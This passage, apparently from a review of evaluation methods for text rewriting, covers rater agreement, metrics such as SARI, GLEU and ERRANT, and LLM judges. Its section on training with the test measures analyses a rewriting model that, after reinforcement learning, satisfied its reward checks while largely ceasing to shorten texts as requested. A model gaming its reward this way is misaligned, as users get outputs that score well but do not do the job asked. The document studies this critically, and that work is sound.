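In *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025) found an ICC of only 0.05 to 0.23 in two existing collections, one of them SimpEval. When they had three experts in language technology rate 80 new simplifications on a five-point scale with a clear rubric, the ICC was 0.67. They attribute the higher agreement to the instructions, the rubric and the quality of the sentence pairs.

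But the new outputs also differed a lot in quality. They came from four versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, the largest with about 70 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest. For example, one source sentence explains that chemical plants that adopt advanced payment systems need strong cybersecurity. The smallest model's rewrite says that the payment systems keep things safe, which is nearly the reverse, while the largest model's rewrite keeps the original meaning. Raters don't need a rubric to agree that the largest model's rewrite is better.

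The rubric may still have helped, because a narrow range of quality may not fully explain the low agreement in the older collections. One of them mixes simplifications written by people with output from four older systems, so its sentences probably varied in quality, yet its raters barely agreed on simplicity (ICC 0.05). Isolating the rubric's effect would require rating the same 80 pairs with and without it.

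Agreement also varies by criterion. In *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025), three native German speakers with relevant expertise rated 360 simplified news sentences. Alpha was 0.78 for meaning, 0.37 for simplicity and 0.38 for fluency. The low alpha for fluency fits the pattern above, as more than half of the sentences got full marks for it. Scores for meaning were the most spread out, with about a third of the sentences at the maximum and a cluster at 0.

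The study's main agreement figure is an alpha of 0.75 for the total score, which the paper compares with SimpEval's 0.32. The total is calculated from the scores for meaning, simplicity and fluency. If any of these is below 25, the total is the lowest of the three. Otherwise, meaning and simplicity count for 40% each and fluency for 20%. A cluster of sentences scored 0 for meaning because they had lost content, which is easy to spot, so their totals were also 0. The raters therefore agree on the total mainly because they agree on meaning, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they share an idea of what "simple" means.

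### Changes of meaning

Agreement figures are hardest to interpret when serious faults are rare. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, researchers in language technology judged whether 109 rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning, with two people judging each claim. They agreed on 78.9% of the claims, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.71. The paper concludes that the annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but not on which claims contained one.

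Both annotators saw a change of meaning in seven claims, and only one of them saw it in another 23. So if one annotator flagged a claim, the chance that the other had flagged it too was only 38%. A developer's list of faulty rewrites would contain seven claims if both annotators had to object, or 30 if one objection were enough.

Agreement was lowest for claims that a language model had rewritten in a more cautious tone (kappa = 0.09), although this figure is very uncertain because there were only 27 such claims. If a rewrite says that a method "appears to outperform" its rivals where the paper said "outperforms", one annotator might see only a change of tone and another a weaker claim.

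### Why raters disagree

Bryant and Ng argue that agreement coefficients suit proofreading badly, because two people who correct a sentence in different but valid ways count as disagreeing. They cite an experiment in which two native speakers filled in one missing preposition in each of 200 sentences. Kappa was 0.7, and in many of the mismatches both answers were acceptable. Raters may also agree that something is wrong but not on where the error lies. In "had go", for example, one person might mark "go" as the error and another the whole verb.

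This objection applies mostly to people who write corrections and less to raters who judge a finished text, but those raters disagree too. In another experiment that Bryant and Ng describe, three people only had to decide whether each of 200 sentences was correct, and the kappas were 0.16, 0.23 and 0.40. They probably disagreed because native speakers differ in how much awkwardness they will accept.

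Raters can also disagree because two outputs are about equally good. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, raters chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the original writer. Agreement was low, with an AC1 of 0.30 and an alpha of 0.10. It rose as the two rewrites differed more in style, but the correlation was weak (0.17), so small differences in style explain only some of the disagreement.

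Vague criteria are a separate problem. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies often let raters decide for themselves what "simple" means, which depends on a rater's education and knowledge of the subject. A doctor might find "hypertension" simpler than "high blood pressure" because it is one word. Raters who know little about a subject may also miss errors in a simplification that reads smoothly.

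Even with the same definitions, people may disagree about how much a rewrite should change. In Bryant and Ng's study of ten correctors, the one who made the most edits made more than twice as many as the one who made the fewest, and people who edit so differently probably also judge edits differently. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports agreement for several kinds of generated text. Agreement was lowest for paraphrasing, at 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 overall. The paper suggests that the line between keeping the meaning and acceptably changing the structure is often unclear.

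These figures look high next to the kappas above, but they come from a different index, which compares the variance of the ratings with the largest possible variance. If raters using a five-point scale chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin, this index would be about 0.94 and kappa would be 0.

SEEDA gives a rough idea of how much such lasting differences matter. Kappa was 0.71 when raters were compared with themselves and 0.41 when they were compared with each other. The shortfall from 1 to 0.71 comes from each rater's own inconsistency. The further drop to 0.41 comes mostly from differences between people, since raters who shared the same standards and differed only through lapses of attention and arbitrary choices on close calls would agree with each other about as well as with themselves.

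Finally, some raters are careless. Items with a known answer are a better test of this than self-agreement, because a careful rater may also waver between two equally good sentences. The scrambled sentences in SimpEval averaged 35, which was 20 points below the worst real system, so most of those raters were clearly reading. The study of student texts excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and agreement was still low.

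### What the remedies can fix

#### Training and selection

Training helps most when raters have misunderstood the criteria. Wu and Arase gave each rater a tutorial of two and a half hours and a qualification test, then reviewed 200 of each rater's marks and had raters redo inconsistent work. For one task, they chose three raters because their test marks agreed well, with an ICC of 0.72. This is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it also excludes careful people with unusual views. The 0.72 isn't independent evidence of agreement, since it was the reason for choosing these raters.

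For marking errors, Wu and Arase used discussion until everyone agreed. This works well for oversights, such as a missing name that one person overlooked and a colleague can point out. It is less suitable for differences of taste, where the final label may be the view of the most confident person, and nobody can tell afterwards which labels were unanimous from the start.

#### Clearer rules

In hard cases, the annotators who judged scientific claims were told to imagine evidence, such as a table of results, that would support one version of the claim but not the other. If such evidence could exist, the meaning had changed. By this test, "approximately 20% better" differs in meaning from "20% better", but "our fantastic method" means the same as "our method".

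Kappa was still 0.25, and one of the guide's examples may show why. It counts changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a shift of tone. But if a method won nine comparisons out of ten, that result would support "arguably" and not "consistently", so the example conflicts with the rule. Raters have to use their judgment in cases the rules don't cover, and rewriting always involves many of these.

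#### More raters

Averaging several people's marks reduces individual noise. If one rater's marks have an ICC of r, the average of k raters' marks has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). The table applies this formula to the figures that Liu and colleagues calculated.

| Ratings | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, simplicity | 0.05 | 0.15 | 71 |
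| News sentences, fluency | 0.15 | 0.35 | 23 |
| News sentences, meaning | 0.21 | 0.45 | 15 |
| SimpEval, overall quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 14 |
| New benchmark with rubric, overall quality | 0.67 | 0.86 | 2 |

Most rewriting studies use three to five raters per output. That is enough for the last row but far too few for the others, at least when the goal is a reliable score for each output and not only an average for each system.

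Adding raters doesn't fix a vague question, however. If 70 people each have their own idea of "simple", their average rating will be stable, but it will combine judgments of different things. An average can also misrepresent every rater when they split into two groups. If half want a proofreader to leave awkward wording alone and half want it improved, a light correction and a heavy one could both average 50 out of 100, even though every rater strongly prefers one of them.

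#### Labels for single edits

In SEEDA, raters agreed more about whole sentences (kappa 0.41) than about individual edits (0.28), though one might expect smaller questions to produce more agreement. The comparison isn't quite direct, because the 0.28 measures agreement on rankings that the researchers calculated from the raters' edit labels. Short sentences have few edits, so one different label can reverse the order of two corrections. But the raters also had to decide for themselves which parts of the source sentence were errors, which gave them another way to disagree.

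More detailed labels can lower agreement. Wu and Arase criticise an earlier scheme with 21 types of simplification edit for producing low agreement, and cut their own list to seven types of error. Still, error labels show what raters disagree about, which a score such as 2 out of 3 does not. If a rater writes "this drops the word 'maybe'", a colleague can check it.

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters marked errors in machine translations, and then the same rater or another one reviewed the marks, deleting wrong ones and adding missing ones. After this second pass, two separate groups of raters agreed with each other more closely. Because a second rater might simply accept the existing marks, the researchers also planted false ones. On average the raters removed most of these, but a minority often left them in place. The method therefore suits errors missed in the first pass, and planted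 marks can identify people who shouldn't do second passes. Nobody seems to have tried it on elaboration or paraphrasing, where a second rater would often be changing a matter of opinion rather than correcting a mistake.

#### Keeping disagreement as data

Disagreement between raters is useful information if it reflects real differences between readers. A rewrite that four of five raters accept and one considers misleading can have the same average score as one that all five find slightly flawed, but someone writing to a client might well prefer the slightly flawed version. Researchers can preserve this difference by publishing every rater's marks, or by reporting both how many outputs at least one rater rejected and how many all of them rejected.

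Many studies remove the disputed cases. To test automatic metrics on SimpEval, Maddela and colleagues used only pairs of simplifications whose ratings differed by more than five points and whose order all the raters agreed on. This is reasonable if each pair needs a dependable answer, but it leaves only the easy pairs. An alpha of 0.32 suggests that many of the comparisons between good modern systems were not easy.

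## Scores computed from reference rewrites

Most published results for rewriting come from automatic metrics because developers want a score every time they change a system. The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so is the quickest way to see which rewrites each metric scores highly.

### Matching edits

The standard score for proofreading is F0.5, which combines precision and recall over edits. This invented learner's sentence contains eight errors:

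> Yestarday I goed to the libary and borrow two book about the Rome, but it were too hard for I.

The reference rewrite corrects all of them:

> Yesterday I went to the library and borrowed two books about Rome, but they were too hard for me.

Suppose a system writes "Yesterday I went to the library and borrow two books about the Rome, but it were too difficult for I." It has made five edits. Four match the reference, and the fifth needlessly replaces "hard" with "difficult". Precision is 4/5 = 0.8 and recall is 4/8 = 0.5, so

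F0.5 = (1.25 × 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71

Now suppose the two versions swap places, with the thorough correction as the output and the patchy one as the reference. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.8:

F0.5 = (1.25 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.5 / 0.925 = 0.54

A formula that weighted precision and recall equally would give both outputs 0.62. The output that scores 0.54 has no errors left, and it scores lower only because the person who wrote the reference missed some of the errors it corrected.

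A system returns only a finished sentence, so the two programs that calculate this score must first identify the edits, and they do so differently. M2, the scorer from the 2014 competition, divides the changes into edits in whichever way best matches the reference. ERRANT divides them by linguistic rules and labels each edit by type, so researchers can also see a separate F0.5 for verb tense or spelling. Both require an exact match, so a system that writes "difficult" where the reference has "hard" gets no credit for that edit, even though the words are synonyms.

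### Matching words

GLEU compares word sequences. It is a variant of BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, which measures what share of the output's sequences also occur in the reference. For sequences of n words, GLEU calculates

pₙ = (sequences shared with the reference − unchanged sequences that the reference changed) / (all sequences in the output)

BLEU measures the share of word sequences in the output that also appear in the reference. It does this for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four results, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

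The subtraction is meant to stop systems from scoring well by leaving errors alone, but it works only if the reference changes a lot. If the reference changes one word near the middle of a 20-word sentence, a system that returns the sentence untouched gets a GLEU score of 0.71. Of its 20 single words, 19 match and one is penalised, so p₁ is (19 − 1)/20 = 0.90. The changed word belongs to two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four, so p₂ is 0.79, p₃ is 0.67 and p₄ is 0.53. If the reference changes two words that are far apart, the untouched sentence scores 0.31.

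SARI, a metric designed for simplification, measures how closely a system matches the reference in which words it adds, keeps and deletes.

- Source text: The physician administered medication to alleviate pain.
- Reference rewrite: The doctor gave drugs to ease pain.
- Output: The doctor gave medication to relieve pain.

| Operation | Output | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
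| Add | doctor, gave, relieve | doctor, gave, drugs, ease | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.57 |
| Keep | the, medication, to, pain | the, to, pain | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| Delete | physician, administered, alleviate | physician, administered, medication, alleviate | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |

F1 is the F score that weights precision and recall equally. SARI is the average of the three values, here 0.76, which papers usually print as 76. The full metric repeats the calculation for sequences of two, three and four words, which normally lowers the score.

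Papers don't all use the same formula for SARI. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues describe it as the average of three F1 scores, as above, while Zhu and colleagues use only precision for deletions, which gives the same output a score of 81. Many published comparisons rely on differences smaller than the one between these two scores.

SARI does not measure meaning. The output "The doctor gave drugs to cause pain" shares every word with the reference except one, and scores 92 by either definition. The sensible rewrite with "relieve" scores at least 11 points lower.

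### What copying earns

The natural baseline for these scores is the score for returning the source text unchanged. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues report this baseline for all ten test sets in EditEval, alongside scores for eight language models from 2022 or earlier. The table gives each set's score for copying and the best score of any model, averaged over the different wordings of the instruction.

| Test set | SARI: copying | SARI: best model | GLEU: copying | GLEU: best model |
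|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, JFLEG | 26.7 | 61.8 | 40.5 | 59.3 |
| Fluency, ITERATER | 32.3 | 52.1 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| Clarity, ITERATER | 29.5 | 38.4 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Coherence, ITERATER | 31.3 | 35.9 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 21.1 | 42.5 | | |
| Simplification, TurkCorpus | 26.3 | 38.8 | | |
| Simplification, ASSET | 20.7 | 38.0 | | |
| Removing bias | 31.9 | 54.5 | | |
| Updating, FRUIT | 29.8 | 39.6 | | |
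| Updating, WAFER-INSERT | 33.6 | 34.9 | | |

On the three ITERATER sets, which contain sentences from Wikipedia, news and scientific papers, copying the input unchanged earns a higher GLEU score than any of the eight models. Even with the most favourable instruction for each model, the best model scores were 87.0, 63.3 and 77.1, so copying still scored higher on coherence and almost tied on clarity. Each sentence has only one reference, which differs little from the original.

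Copying the input raises SARI less, because it can earn credit only for keeping words, which is at most about a third of the available points. A system with a SARI of 35 may therefore be barely better than one that leaves the text unchanged, and a reader who assumes the scale starts at 0 will badly overrate it.

The two metrics can also give opposite results for the same system. On JFLEG, the version of RewriteLM that Shu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning got a SARI of 55, twice the score for copying, but a GLEU of 22.9, a little over half the score for copying. Its GLEU was 40.4 before that training. The score most likely fell because the model learned to rewrite more heavily and at greater length, which lowers GLEU because every extra sequence counts in the denominator.

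### Checks that need no reference

Some measures compare the output only with the source text, so they don't depend on one person's wording. Shu et al. and Zhu et al. use four such measures.

| Check | Calculation | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | probability that the output follows from the source text | additions and changes |
| Reverse entailment | probability that the source text follows from the output | omissions |
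| Length ratio | words in the output / words in the source text | failure to shorten or expand |
| Edit ratio | fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the source text into the output / words in the source text | copying |

The source "He likes the dogs a lot, according to his parents" has ten words and the rewrite "He is fond of the dogs" has six, so the length ratio is 0.6. Turning the source into the rewrite takes nine edits, so the edit ratio is 0.9. Reverse entailment should be low because the rewrite doesn't mention the parents.

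Good scores differ by task. Shortening removes some detail, so reverse entailment should fall somewhat, and elaboration adds detail, so forward entailment should fall. An unchanged copy of the source gets perfect entailment in both directions, so the entailment scores mean little without the edit ratio.

The printed edit ratios are unreliable, however. Turning a ten-word text into a 30-word text takes at least 20 insertions, so the edit ratio can never be less than the length ratio minus 1. In the appendix to RewriteLM, Shu and colleagues list an average length ratio of 5.87 for the basic PaLM 2 model and an edit ratio of 1.22, which should be at least 4.87 by their own definition. Their best model has a length ratio of 1.91 and an edit ratio of 0.29, which should be at least 0.91. The figures for the human rewrites in the same paper do obey the rule (elaborations have a length ratio of 2.07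 and an edit ratio of 1.34), so the edit ratios for the model outputs were probably calculated differently. Shu and colleagues may have counted those edits in words but divided by the length in characters, though this is a guess.

Zhu and colleagues have the same problem with their human elaborations, for which they report a length ratio of 3.1 but an edit ratio of 0.15. Dividing by characters wouldn't explain this mismatch. They also observed that edit ratios above 0.2 often came from invented content, but their human formal rewrites average 0.26. Edit ratios may still be useful for comparing systems within one table, but not as a threshold for other studies.

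*ParaScore* builds the conflict between keeping the meaning and changing the words into a single score. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) defines it for a source text X, a reference R and an output C:

ParaScore = max(Sim(X, C), Sim(R, C)) + ω × DS(X, C)

Sim is BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's internal representations, so "doctor" and "physician" count as similar. The metric takes the larger of the two similarities, so an output isn't penalised for differing from the reference if it stays close to the source text. DS rewards changed wording. If d is the edit distance on a scale from 0 to 1, DS is −1 for a copy, rises linearly to 0.35 at d = 0.35 and stays there, so changing more words doesn't raise it further. The weight ω controls how much DS affects the score. With ω at 0.05, a copy scores 0.95, and a paraphrase with d of at least 0.35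 beats it if its similarity is above about 0.93.

A reference-free version omits R. Like every similarity score, both versions may fall only slightly when a rewrite reverses the meaning, because phrases such as "able to attend" and "unable to attend" are very similar in wording and in most contexts of use.

### Agreement with human judges

In meta-evaluation, researchers check whether a metric ranks systems as people do. Kobayashi and colleagues did this using SEEDA's human rankings. They started with 12 of SEEDA's 15 sets of sentences, then added either the unchanged source text or the two fluent sets, one written by experts and one by GPT-3.5. The table shows the correlation between each metric's scores and the human scores for the systems. A correlation of −1 would mean that the metric reverses the human order.

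| Metric | 12 ordinary sets | With unchanged text | With the two fluent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 0.79 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| ERRANT | 0.70 | 0.93 | −0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.85 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| SOME | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| IMPARA | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

M2 and ERRANT are compared with the ranking from judging edits, and the other metrics with the ranking from judging whole sentences. Against the whole-sentence ranking, ERRANT reaches only 0.56 on the 12 ordinary sets.

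Including the unchanged text as a system in a proofreading benchmark raises every metric's correlation with human ratings, because it gets the lowest scores from both human raters and the metrics. Adding any other very bad system can have the same effect.

The fluent sets, by contrast, lead the human ranking, but their many changes rarely match the references, so M2 and ERRANT count most of them as errors. These two sets, rated high by humans and low by the metric, are enough to make the whole correlation negative. More references hardly help. Adding 11 minimal-edit references moved ERRANT's correlation from −0.50 to −0.46, and adding three fluent references as well left it at −0.46. A sentence can be rewritten fluently in so many ways that three references cover almost none of them. GLEU's correlation improved more, rising to 0.28, because GLEU can reward a shared phrase even when the rest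 of the sentence differs.

#### Metrics that learn from examples

SOME and IMPARA avoid the problem by not using references. SOME uses three small models trained to predict human ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning preservation. IMPARA was trained on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, without human ratings. It checks that the output resembles the source text and then estimates the output's quality.

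Metrics such as SOME are also better at judging single sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues found that ERRANT agreed with the raters on which correction was better in 57% of the edit-based comparisons, and in 51%, close to chance, once the fluent sets were included. In the sentence-based comparisons, SOME agreed with them 77% of the time without the fluent sets and 76% with them.

Their correlations near 0.93 still need some caution. The two fluent sets are so far from the rest that they raise the correlation for SOME and lower it for ERRANT. When Kobayashi and colleagues looked at only four systems of similar quality at a time, the correlations for most metrics swung between positive and negative, though SOME was the steadiest.

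These metrics also measure preservation of meaning only loosely. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, point out that SOME normally gives grammar a weight of 0.55, fluency 0.43 and meaning only 0.02. They show that fluent text that doesn't correct the source can outscore the best real systems on this kind of metric. This matters little when researchers compare systems designed to correct text, but it matters if a developer trains a system to maximise the score.

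Nearly all current systems rewrite fluently, so the most important weakness of metrics today is that they struggle to tell one fluent rewrite from another. Ryu and colleagues separated SEEDA's edit-based comparisons by the style of the two corrections. SOME agreed with the raters in 67% of the comparisons between a rewrite and a traditional correction, but in only 54% of those between two rewrites. ERRANT's agreement fell from 40% to 32%. Their own metric, SURE, which they trained on preferences between minimal and fluent corrections, had the highest agreement in both groups, but it also fell, from 73% to 58%.

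Training a model directly on human preferences may work better. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) trained one on SEEDA's human comparisons. In five-fold cross-validation, the model picked the preferred correction 84% of the time. If some test comparisons used the same source sentences as the training comparisons, that figure is probably too high for unfamiliar text.

#### Simplification

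Evidence for SARI is much weaker than for the learned proofreading metrics. Scialom and colleagues compared it with human ratings of simplicity and found a correlation of 0.25 for system outputs and 0.10 for human-written simplifications. The best predictor for the human-written simplifications was an old readability formula that uses only sentence length and word length. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.35 for those texts, but it failed on the system outputs, with −0.09.

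On system outputs, BERTScore correlated better than SARI with human ratings of simplicity (0.42), although it can't detect simplicity. For example, it treats "physician" and "doctor" as almost the same. Scialom and colleagues explain the result by the close correlation between human ratings of fluency, meaning and simplicity on system outputs, which makes a metric that detects any one of them appear to detect all three. On the human-written texts, where these ratings are less closely correlated, BERTScore's correlation with simplicity dropped to 0.09.

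The field still relies on SARI. *Taming CATS* (2026) reports it alongside newer metrics, but warns that SARI favours word-level changes and that similarity scores reward copying.

### Partial credit for similar edits

Learned metrics return a score without showing which edits were wrong, so a developer learns little from them. In *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tried to keep the detail of ERRANT without requiring exact matches.

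UOT-ERRANT first extracts the edits as ERRANT does. For each edit, a language model converts both the corrected sentence and a version with that edit undone into lists of numbers. The difference between the lists is a vector that represents what the edit did. The vector's length is the edit's weight, and edits with similar effects have vectors that lie close together.

The program then treats the output's edits as piles of earth and the reference's edits as holes, and looks for the cheapest way to move the earth. Moving it between similar edits costs little. "Unbalanced" optimal transport, the version used here, allows some earth to stay where it is and some holes to stay empty, as should happen when a system overcorrects or misses an error. From the amount moved, the program calculates

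precision = weight moved / total weight of the output's edits

recall = weight moved / total weight of the reference's edits

and combines them into F0.5 as usual. ERRANT is the special case in which every edit weighs 1 and earth can move only between identical edits.

One example sentence in the paper ends "may suffer the pain in the entire life". The reference changes this to "may suffer their entire life", and a system changed it to "may suffer pain throughout their life". The reference and the system both corrected an earlier verb from "are" to "is". ERRANT matches only the verb correction, which is one of the system's four edits and one of the reference's three, so F0.5 is 0.26. UOT-ERRANT also gives some credit for deleting "the" and introducing "their", which is closer to how a reader would judge the sentence.

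With fluent expert corrections as references, ERRANT's correlation with SEEDA's ranking of all 14 sets, including the fluent ones, was about 0. UOT-ERRANT raised this to 0.45, but SOME and IMPARA reached 0.97 in the same test.

The new metric also handles small mechanical changes poorly. Edits to capitals and spacing have an average weight of 0.17, compared with 1.41 for spelling corrections, so correcting "libary" counts about eight times as much as capitalising a name. In a set of texts by native speakers, where punctuation made up 32% of all edits (against 6% in SEEDA), UOT-ERRANT had the lowest correlation of the six reference-based metrics. The edits in the proofread message to Sam are mostly to capitals and punctuation, so this metric would be a poor choice for evaluating it.

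*JELV* (2025) trains a model to judge whether each edit is valid, then uses it to add acceptable edits to the references. In tests by Ryu and colleagues, a later version reached 0.97 on the ordinary sets and 0.95 with the fluent ones, which suggests that edit-based scoring can work if the list of acceptable edits is long enough.

All these correlations depend on the set-up. For ERRANT, on the same 12 ordinary sets and against the same edit-based human ranking, the rank correlation is 0.36 according to Ryu and colleagues, 0.67 according to Kobayashi and colleagues, and 0.90 in the 2026 paper on optimal transport. The studies combined sentence scores into system scores differently, and may have used different references. A new metric's lead of a few hundredths over an old one is meaningless unless the same researchers ran both.

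### Training on the measures used for testing

A metric that roughly tracks quality can stop doing so once a system learns to maximise it, but developers sometimes have no alternative to training on one. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) used SARI as the reward because Catalan has no metric that works without references, and lists this choice among its main limitations.

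Both Google rewriting models were trained using the same kinds of measures later reported in their test results. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their on-device model directly with a weighted sum of the two entailment scores, the length ratio and the edit ratio, plus a penalty for repetition. The weights depend on the task, and for shortening they are 1 for forward entailment, 0.4 for reverse entailment, −0.2 for the length ratio and 0.4 for the edit ratio. Shu and colleagues trained the automatic scorer used to train their final model to give higher scores to outputs that passed thresholds for entailment and edit ratio.

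If the models learned only to satisfy the checks during training, their other scores should not improve. The table compares each model's scores on its own benchmark before and after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Part of the training signal | RewriteLM | On-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | yes | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.93 |
| Reverse entailment | yes | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
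| Edit ratio | yes | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| SARI | no | 40.9 → 40.7 | 46.2 → 47.1 |
| BLEU | no | 23.6 → 24.6 | 27.8 → 30.5 |

The on-device model improved on both SARI and BLEU, so its gains are probably more than an artefact of the reward. The evidence is weaker for RewriteLM, because reverse entailment rose clearly but SARI fell slightly and GLEU stayed at 9.6. The human ratings add only a little support, since content preservation gained fewer than five marks in total over the 80 items.

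RewriteLM's thresholds may also have taught it to write longer outputs. The paper gives 1.2 as the minimum edit ratio for a good output. The number of edits needed to turn one text into another is never more than the number of words in the longer text, so by the stated definition only outputs at least 1.2 times as long as the source could pass, and every shortened output would fail. The 1.2 may be a misprint, or the program may have calculated the ratio differently. Either way, reverse entailment could have had a similar effect, because it penalises omissions.

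The outputs grew longer after reinforcement learning, whatever the cause. On the shortening items, they went from 65% of the source length to 94%. Both entailment scores, the edit ratio, SARI, BLEU and GLEU rose on those items, even though the model had almost stopped shortening the texts.

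## Language models as judges of rewrites

A language-model judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to rate or compare outputs. Because its prompt includes the request, it can mark down outputs that kept 94% of a text's length when the request was to shorten it, whatever their entailment scores, as a human reader who knew the request would have done. It needs no reference rewrites and costs much less than human raters, but how closely its ratings match theirs depends on the task, the judge and the raters.

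### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the request, the source text, the output, a question and a scale. For the message to Sam, it might begin like this:

> A user asked for a more formal version of the source text below. On a scale from 1 to 5, how well does the rewrite keep the meaning of the source text? Ignore its style. Explain your answer in one sentence, then give the score in brackets.

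The fixed format lets a short program collect thousands of scores. Writing the rubric, which defines the points on the scale, takes most of the work. The simplest approach is to reuse the instructions for human raters, as *AutoMetrics* (2025) does for SimpEval, the collection of rated simplifications. A sentence gets 100 if it is fully simplified, entirely fluent and keeps the core meaning, and 25 if it is no simpler than the original and loses the meaning. A sentence that is simple and fluent but loses the meaning has no obvious place on this scale. Korobeynikova and colleagues criticise the rubric's underlying assumption that all three qualities rise and fall together. *CARE* (2026) avoids the problem by having the judge rate one quality at a time. A judge rating meaning, for example, has to ignore fluency and simplicity unless they alter the meaning.

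Worked examples in the prompt can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues had one judge rate simplifications by four Llama 3 models of different sizes and checked whether the larger models scored higher, as they had with human raters. The correlation between score and model size was 0.63 when the prompt contained several scored examples, but 0.34 with one example, because the judge gave most outputs 4 out of 5. Asking the judge for reasons barely changed the correlation, but it lowered the largest model's average from nearly 5 to 4.52, which leaves room for better systems to score higher. The average score from seven judges correlated with model size more strongly than any single judge's scores. However, model size is only a proxy for quality, and a judge could do well on this test by rewarding any habit typical of large models' prose.

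A judge can compare two outputs and choose the better one or call a tie, instead of scoring each separately. Researchers usually hide the systems' names and vary the order of the outputs, because either can affect the judge's choice.

Finally, researchers check the judge against human ratings. They report a correlation between the two sets of scores or the share of pairs in which the judge and the human raters preferred the same output. Many papers convert that share into Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If a judge agrees with people on 83.1% of pairs, tau is 0.831 − 0.169 = 0.662.

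### Grammar

That tau of 0.662 is the best result in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024), which tested three models as judges on SEEDA, the collection of human judgments of corrected learner sentences. Some prompts listed the edits and others showed the whole corrected sentence. GPT-4 did best when it judged whole sentences and was told to focus on fluency. SOME, a small metric trained on human ratings, agreed with people on 75% of the same pairs.

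Later studies repeated the test with other models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people's whole-sentence preferences, and how strongly its ranking of systems correlated with theirs. "With fluent sets" means the test also included SEEDA's two fluent sets.

| Judge (year of test) | Pairs matched | Pairs matched, with fluent sets | System correlation | System correlation, with fluent sets |
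|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | 63% | 61% | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, fluency prompt (2024) | 82% | 80% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini (2025) | 61% | 58% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 60% | 58% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (2025) | 59% | 57% | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2026) | 74% | 75% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 (2026) | | 83% | | |

The 2025 figures come from *gec-metrics*, in which Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) rebuilt the judge with the 2024 researchers' code and prompts. They also tested it against the older human ranking of the 2014 competition systems. The three judges' rankings correlated with the human one at between −0.07 and −0.25, while SOME reached 0.96. The judges still agreed with people on 60% to 67% of individual pairs. A judge can choose the better correction most of the time and still rank systems badly if its mistakes keep favouring the same systems.

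The 2025 judges and GPT-4.1 mini, which Ryu and colleagues tested, are smaller and cheaper than GPT-4. The good result from 2024 therefore does not carry over to every model, even newer ones. Strong models have improved only a little on this test. In *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, GPT-5 matched people on 83% of pairs, against 80% for GPT-4. Disagreement among the raters may leave little room for higher scores.

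Comparisons between two fluent rewrites are the hardest to judge. When Ryu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge edits, it agreed with people on 70% of comparisons between a rewrite and a traditional correction, but on only 52% of those between two rewrites, which is about chance.

Disagreement among several judges helps to identify the hard cases. Ryu and colleagues showed four people 50 pairs on which three judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split. At least three of the four people agreed on 31 of the first 50 pairs but only 19 of the second 50, so people also found the disputed pairs harder. Where people agreed, their choice matched the judges' unanimous choice on 24 of 31 pairs (77%) and the split judges' majority choice on 11 of 19 (58%).

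Even unanimous judges were therefore wrong about a quarter of the time, with a margin of error of about 15 points. This matters for setups like the one in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, where people decide only the cases on which two judges disagree. That saves a lot of work, but nobody checks for mistakes that both judges make.

Ryu and colleagues also checked whether the judges were biased towards heavy rewriting. In the 12 pairs where people agreed and only one correction was a rewrite, people preferred the rewrite ten times and the judges eight times. The judges therefore showed no sign of this bias, though 12 pairs can't rule it out.

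### Simplification

Model judges have done worse on simplification, especially when scoring simplicity itself. Korobeynikova and colleagues had three small open models and three human raters score the same simplified German news sentences. The models' average scores correlated with the humans' at 0.77 for meaning, 0.45 for fluency and 0.28 for simplicity.

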